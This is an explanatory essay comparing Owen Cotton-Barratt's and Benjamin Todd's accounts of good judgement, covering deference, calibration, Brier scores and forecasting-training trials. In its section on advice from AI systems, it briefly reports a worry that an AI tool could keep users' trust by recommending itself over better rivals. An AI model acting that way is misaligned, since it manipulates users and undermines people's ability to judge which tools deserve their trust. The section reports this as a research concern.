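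In *Dangers of deference* (September 2022), the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that people who copy an opinion miss the detail that produced it, so they cannot act on it well or revise it correctly when new evidence arrives. He adds that people who expect to defer have less reason to look for evidence, and that they may copy beliefs a leader only pretends to hold for public relations. He recommends giving substantial weight to what people can see for themselves, but thinks the world is too complicated for "just defer less" to work as general advice. He agreed, however, that it suits effective altruists, whom he considers especially deferential.

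In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), Benson-Tilsen gives an example from his own career. When people asked in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he gave a technical justification. He now wishes he had said he was working on it mainly because Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential early writer on the dangers of AI, was. He thinks widespread deference to Yudkowsky led the field to put too much into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build human-level AI. In his view, people could have kept deferring and still avoided this shared failure if they had said openly that they were deferring.

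The commenter Wei Dai replied that some of Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes had seemed obvious at the time, and that people planning a career in AI safety could have become experts on these questions themselves. Benson-Tilsen answered that each question could take a career, though he had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer. Dai's objection has some force. If everyone openly follows one strategist, nobody will mistake this for independent agreement, but they will all still make the strategist's mistakes unless someone checks the strategist's reasoning.

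Benson-Tilsen's *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) suggests ways to make that checking easier. People can name their sources, say what would make them stop trusting an expert, and separate what they observed from what they heard. Someone who cannot defend a borrowed view can direct critics to the person it came from. Benson-Tilsen leaves open how to choose whom to trust about whom to trust, the same regress that Cotton-Barratt describes.

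### Advice from AI systems

In Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors later described "deep briefing", in which an AI system prepares the kind of summary that a well-informed chief of staff might write. The summary would set out the main options and trade-offs, with a confidence level for each point, and the system would expand any part on request. They want it to inform people's decisions rather than make them, because outsourcing decisions entirely could gradually disempower humanity if taken too far. For the advert, a briefing might include the fact that the snappiness rule came from marketers and leave the weights to the person deciding, though what it included would still influence those weights.

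The two main difficulties they expect are giving the system context that people often struggle to put into words, which is Sarah's problem with Aditi, and getting it to analyse unusual situations reliably. They think the system could be useful before it can balance its own analyses, because people would check its conclusions at first.

Their colleague Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), proposes that AI should advise users and leave decisions to them. He wrote several scenarios and compared the answers he wanted with those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In one, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after ambiguous warning signs. The models mostly gave detailed strategic analyses and rarely addressed whether the decision needed more people, more information or a better process. Davidson spent only a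 couple of days on the work and judged the answers himself, so the comparison is weak evidence of how common the fault is.

In an April 2026 article for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt warn that people may trust AI tools too much or too little, because it is often hard to say what good reasoning looks like. People who leave more of their thinking to AI may also lose the ability to think critically, and so become worse at noticing bad advice.

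In Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026), Cotton-Barratt and Lukas Finnveden add that an early tool could win people's trust and keep it by recommending itself over better rivals. Developers could use other AI systems to check such tools, but someone would have to ensure that the checkers' errors do not compound. They worry less about forecasting, where a tool can build a track record. They worry most about conceptual research, where people easily mistake a satisfying answer for a correct one and may adopt a tool before anyone can tell whether it helps. They want outsiders to be able to inspect how these tools work and measure how they behave, so that people have some basis for deciding which to trust.

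## Benjamin Todd's account compared

Benjamin Todd, whose question prompted Cotton-Barratt's essay, published his own account for 80,000 Hours on 9 September 2020, three weeks after the essay. He defines judgement as "the ability to weigh complex information and reach calibrated conclusions". He chose a narrow definition because he thinks a broad one that includes making good decisions, such as the Cambridge Dictionary's, makes judgement a central trait almost by definition.

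For Todd, someone with good judgement can focus on the right questions, combine many pieces of weak evidence and give each its proper weight, resist common cognitive biases, and reach well-calibrated conclusions. Focusing on the right questions goes beyond his definition, since a person could weigh information well and reach calibrated conclusions about something that doesn't matter.

Todd distinguishes judgement from intelligence, strategy, expertise and decision-making. He thinks of intelligence as closer to processing speed. It helps people make connections and solve well-defined problems but doesn't stop them being overconfident. Strategy means finding priorities and planning for them, and a good backup plan can make judgement less necessary. Expertise helps, but many experts don't judge accurately. Decision-making depends on judgement, intelligence and strategy.

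On Todd's view, an investor who correctly gives a start-up a 10% chance of success, then puts all their savings into it, may have good judgement and still be bad at making decisions. In Cotton-Barratt's sense, the investor has poor judgement, because the whole process tends to end badly. Cotton-Barratt's notion is closer to what Todd calls decision-making, although Todd describes it as "a bit broader" than his own notion of judgement.

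How far judgement differs from intelligence is partly an empirical question. Todd says that rationality, as studied by the psychologist Keith Stanovich, has a correlation of about 0.7 with intelligence, which would mean they share about half their variance. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, cite correlations of only 0.20 to 0.35 from Stanovich's work, and 0.23 between intelligence and accuracy among forecasters. Those figures imply a shared variance of only 4% to 12%. The studies may have used different tests, but Todd's distinction between judgement and intelligence is much easier to defend if the correlations are this low.

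### Where judgement matters most

Todd argues that people need judgement most where they get little feedback and have no established method to follow. A start-up can try things and see what brings in revenue, engineers have well-tested quantitative rules, and even anthropologists have standard research methods. Someone choosing which global problem to work on has much less guidance. Even in global health, where the data is relatively good, researchers have argued at length about whether deworming is cost-effective. For existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term prospects, the catastrophe can happen only once, so nobody can collect much data on what prevents it. Todd adds that people who never make such decisions themselves still need enough judgement to choose whom to listen to.

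Cotton-Barratt agreed that judgement matters more in fields with poor feedback. But Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition imply that judgement is also hardest to learn in those fields. Todd's advice therefore depends on people carrying skills over from fields with better feedback.

Todd also cites a survey from the 2020 EA Leaders Forum, a meeting of leading figures in effective altruism, on the traits respondents would most like to see in new community members over the next five years. According to 80,000 Hours, good judgement came top with an average score of 5.8, followed by analytical intelligence at 5.1, and an entrepreneurial mindset and independent thinking, both at 5.0. Creativity came last at 3.1.

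A reader called Alex asked whether respondents had used Todd's narrow definition. A high score for judgement in the everyday sense would be unsurprising, because it is useful almost everywhere, while most of the other traits are useful only in some roles. Todd replied that the survey form had included his definition, but he wasn't sure how many people had absorbed it. Cotton-Barratt, one of the respondents, said he had been thinking of something close to his own account and didn't remember paying much attention to the definition in brackets. The survey is therefore decent evidence that these leaders valued something they called judgement, but weak evidence that they valued the particular ability Todd describes.

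### Calibration and being right

Cotton-Barratt found the word "calibrated" in Todd's definition confusing. He said giving calibrated levels of confidence has almost nothing to do with being right more often, so calibration isn't a large part of what he cares about.

Muehlhauser (2016) had already described the problem in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, a review for the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. If half of a set of statements are true, someone who answers "50%" to every one is well calibrated but gives no information about which are true. A useful adviser also needs resolution, the ability to give high probabilities to true statements and low ones to false statements.

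The Brier score measures both at once. It is the average squared difference between the probability given to each statement and the statement's truth value, which is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. The table gives scores for five imaginary people who judge a large set of statements, half of them true.

| Answers | How often the favoured side is right | Brier score |
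|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | No favoured side | 0.25 |
| 90% or 10% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 99% or 1% | 90% | 0.098 |
| 90% or 10% | 70% | 0.25 |
| 70% or 30% | 70% | 0.21 |

The first two people are perfectly calibrated and differ only in resolution. The third tells true statements from false ones as well as the second does, and overconfidence adds only 0.008 to the third person's score. These three cases support Cotton-Barratt's account.

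The fourth person is more typical. Muehlhauser says that without training, people might be right only 70% of the time when they are 90% confident. Such a person knows a fair amount but scores no better than someone who always answers 50%. Calibration alone would improve the score to 0.21, and it could also change what the person does. Suppose a grant of £100,000 would produce £125,000 of benefit if the project succeeded and nothing otherwise. The grant is worth making only if the chance of success is above 80%. Someone who says 90% when the real figure is 70% will make the grant and lose £12,500 on average.

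The objection therefore applies more to Todd's wording than to his account. Todd's second ability is combining weak evidence and weighing it well, and anyone who can do that should also have good resolution. Cotton-Barratt thought that a literal reading of the definition was much narrower than what Todd meant.

Cotton-Barratt also asked whether Todd's notion was roughly the same as his own meta-level judgement, or broader. Todd did not answer in the discussion. Weighing weak evidence resembles weighing perspectives, but Todd's list also includes choosing questions and resisting biases. Meta-level judgement also covers how much weight to give a rule such as "don't lie", which is not a matter of evidence.

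### What training can improve

Todd calls improving judgement an unsolved problem, and most of his advice is about forecasting because he thinks the evidence is best there. He relies heavily on Muehlhauser, who found relatively little research on forecasting in areas without strong models or plentiful data, and who had only skimmed many of the studies he listed.

Todd first recommends an hour or two of calibration training. Trainees say how confident they are in their answers to many factual questions, check the answers and adjust. Muehlhauser cites Doug Hubbard, whose company has trained more than 1,000 people since 2001. Hubbard reports that 80% of them achieved perfect calibration on trivia questions within a few hours, and that the training predicts success in real forecasting. But Hubbard has a commercial interest in the result, and the controlled trial he cites as evidence on real forecasting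 did not assign people at random.

Stronger evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team of researchers, including Tetlock, that competed in forecasting tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four tournaments between 2011 and 2015. The team randomly assigned volunteers either to a control group or to training in probabilistic reasoning that took less than an hour. Each year the volunteers chose questions to forecast from a list of 100 to 150, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

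Trained forecasters had better Brier scores than the control group in all four years. The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 6 to 11%, but its yearly results range from 6% in the third year to 12% in the second. For a calibrated forecaster who is equally confident about every question and scores 0.20, a 10% improvement would mean a score of 0.18. That is like going from being 72% confident and right 72% of the time to being 76% confident and right 76% of the time. This is a useful gain for an hour's work, but it would not turn a poor forecaster into an excellent one.

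Todd says the improvement lasted for several years, but the trial supports this less clearly. Trained forecasters were ahead at both the beginning and the end of each roughly nine-month tournament. However, the team revised the training every year and put returning volunteers back in the same group, so the later results may partly reflect fresh training. The analysis also covers only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, most of whom had some graduate education, and less persistent people may benefit less.

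Muehlhauser thought it plausible that this kind of training mainly improves calibration, while knowledge of a subject improves resolution. In a 2014 paper on the first two tournaments, Barbara Mellers and others found that training in probability improved both. Muehlhauser still recommends learning a lot about the subject one wants to forecast, and warns against overestimating how much forecasting skill carries over between subjects.

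In the fourth year, trained forecasters could mark which of the principles they had learned they used for each forecast. They did best when they used comparison classes, which means starting from how often similar events have happened. To forecast whether a ceasefire will last six months, for example, they would first find out how many past ceasefires did. The principles about politics brought no such benefit. People who chose to use comparison classes may have been better forecasters anyway, but the result is still relevant to Cotton-Barratt's view that writing is a poor way to pass on heuristics. A short course can evidently teach some useful rules for weighing evidence, perhaps because a rule as simple as using comparison classes has few exceptions to learn.

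Practice is harder to assess, because the team didn't assign it at random. Chang and colleagues found that forecasters who returned for another year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. People who made more forecasts on each question did better, but they could also use more recent news. Todd's second recommendation, to practise forecasting and keep score, is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for training.

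### Whether the skill transfers

Misha, a reader who had briefly looked at research on how cognitive skills transfer, doubted that calibration training or forecasting practice would improve judgement in general. People often carry a skill over to a very similar task but not to a distant one. Todd replied that he expected some transfer, though there was less evidence than he would like. He added that he regards forecasting as one part of judgement, so practising it improves that part directly. This answers Misha's doubt only if practice on one kind of forecast improves others, for example if learning to predict elections also makes a researcher better at predicting whether an experiment will work.

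Mellers and colleagues tested whether good forecasters also do well on other measures of judgement. They compared "superforecasters", the top 2% of participants in each year's tournament, with ordinary forecasters and undergraduates. One problem was to work out the chance that a woman who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects 1% of women and the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. Among 1,000 women, about 8 would have the disease and test positive, and about 95 would test positive without having it, so the chance is roughly 8%. Only 40% of the superforecasters got this right, compared with 18% of the ordinary forecasters and 11% of the undergraduates.

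In another task, people gave the range of probabilities that a word such as "possible" could plausibly cover. In the second of two surveys, the average range for "possible" was 38 percentage points wide for superforecasters and 55 for undergraduates. Even the best forecasters found the word very vague, which supports Todd's advice to state confidence in numbers.

Superforecasters came first or tied for first on every type of task. However, the correlations between skills averaged only 0.20 across everyone tested. The study also compared groups that already differed in education, intelligence and experience, so it can't show that training in forecasting caused the better results elsewhere. Most of the tasks also involved probability, which makes them similar to forecasting. To settle Misha's question, researchers would have to randomly assign people to forecasting training and then test them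 on a different kind of judgement, such as choosing which projects to fund.

### Whether judgement is more than forecasting

The commenter Khorton noticed that almost everything in Todd's article was specific to forecasting, and asked whether he thought judgement was mainly forecasting. Todd said the two were very closely related, but that judgement also includes picking the right questions, which forecasting doesn't cover. He was less confident in ways to improve judgement other than forecasting, and edited the article to make this clearer. A forecasting researcher thought it "quite damning" that no other field offered an obvious improvement.

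A few weeks earlier, Linch (2020) had asked other EA Forum users the same question in *How can good generalist judgment be differentiated from skill at forecasting?* One, weeatquince, listed more than thirty aspects of judgement, from agenda setting to knowing whom to trust, and guessed that forecasting made up about 1% of judgement. Linch thought much of the list was closer to forecasting than not, because a good forecaster also needs sound intuitions and trustworthy sources. Todd would have classed many of the items under intelligence, strategy or decision-making.

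Linch later proposed splitting judgement into two mostly distinct parts: forming good enough models of the world, and making good decisions based on them. Forecasting relates directly only to the first part, and covers only some of it. Moderate accuracy on important questions does more good than an outstanding score on useless ones. In science and start-ups, being right where others are wrong can matter more than being right about everything others already know. A group may also need members with different models, even if some of those models are wrong.

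Todd makes a similar point about teams, which may want someone to argue for new ideas even when those ideas are probably wrong. Overconfidence can make this easier, so the habits that make someone well calibrated may also make them less useful to a team.

By contrast, another commenter on Todd's article argued that, apart from basic values, all judgement comes down to prediction. If actions are good or bad because of their consequences, anyone who predicts consequences better will choose better. On this view, picking the right question means predicting which answer would be most useful, and avoiding catastrophic errors means taking unlikely disasters properly into account.

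This argument assumes that only consequences matter. Someone who refuses to lie regardless of the results isn't making a prediction, although the commenter could count the refusal as one of that person's values. Even people who accept the assumption don't have time to predict the value of every question they might ask, so they face the same limit Cotton-Barratt describes for choosing weights.

The commenter also conceded that people can never calibrate this kind of prediction as well as the forecasts in Tetlock's tournaments. The quality of a decision depends on how the chosen option compares with the best alternative, and nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out. So even if all judgement is prediction in a broad sense, the trials tested a part of it that is unusually easy to score.

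### The two accounts side by side

| | Cotton-Barratt | Todd |
|---|---|---|
| What good judgement leads to | Good decisions | Calibrated conclusions |
| What heuristics are for | Telling which decisions are good | Combining weak evidence |
| Main ways to improve | Learn facts and models, test rules against experience, watch people who decide well | Train calibration, practise forecasting, learn the subject, debate with people who judge well |
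| Evidence offered | His own reasoning and experience | Forecasting trials, Muehlhauser's review, anecdotes |
| When to use other people's views | When someone else is better placed to know and accuracy matters more than learning | Often, especially averages of many forecasts, but less where one has private information |

Cotton-Barratt and Todd use the word "heuristic" for different things. "Don't lie" is a heuristic for Cotton-Barratt, but it doesn't help anyone reach a calibrated conclusion about what an advert will do. Using Todd's method, the firm in Cotton-Barratt's example could estimate that the advert has an 80% chance of bringing in more users and a 5% chance of causing a scandal, but it would still have to decide how much honesty matters.

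Cotton-Barratt and Todd both recommend spending time with people who have good judgement. Cotton-Barratt says this lets people see tacit rules in use and ask about them. Todd expects it to provide examples to imitate and immediate feedback. He says many people he knows found debating difficult questions most helpful, but he hasn't seen any research on it. The forecasting tournaments come close to testing the idea. In the 2014 paper, working in teams improved both calibration and resolution, and superforecasters became more accurate after they joined elite teams. Some of this improvement probably came from sharing information, though, and would disappear when a person worked alone.

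Todd's discussion of using other people's estimates starts from Tetlock's finding that the average of many forecasts beats most individuals. If five people's estimates are each typically off by 10 percentage points, and their errors are independent, the average is typically off by about 4.5. If half the variance in their errors comes from a shared source, such as the same misleading article, the average is typically off by about 7.7. Cotton-Barratt focuses more on finding one person who would judge better. This can work when good judges are rare, but it requires some way to recognise them. An average can be accurate even if nobody knows who the best judge is.

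Todd gives no formula for how much weight people should give their own views. He advises them to rely more on themselves when choosing a career, since they know things about their own situation that others don't. On broader issues he wants people to keep forming their own impressions, because an average of people's views is only as well informed as the people in it. He adds that an unpopular project can be worth trying if the upside is much bigger than the downside. For example, a project with a 10% chance of returning 20 times its cost is worth twice its cost on average, so someone can back it while accepting that it will probably fail.

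80,000 Hours has kept editing the article, and between March and August 2026 it replaced the tool it recommends for tracking predictions. The definition and the four abilities still match those MichaelA quoted in 2022, but Todd draws the boundaries less sharply in newer writing. A chapter of his career guide, 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful*, lists "prioritisation, forecasting, and decision-making" together as one skill. He expects this skill to become more valuable as technology makes it easier to get things done, because people will still have to work out what is worth doing.

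In *How not to lose your job to AI* (80,000 Hours, 2025), Todd says AI might soon be better than most people at some kinds of forecasting and decision-making, though he expects humans will have to review the decisions. He still recommends forecasting as a hobby and working with someone who is good at setting priorities. He also advises people to find an area, even a small one, where they can practise developing a strategy, which gives them experience of choosing the questions as well as answering them.
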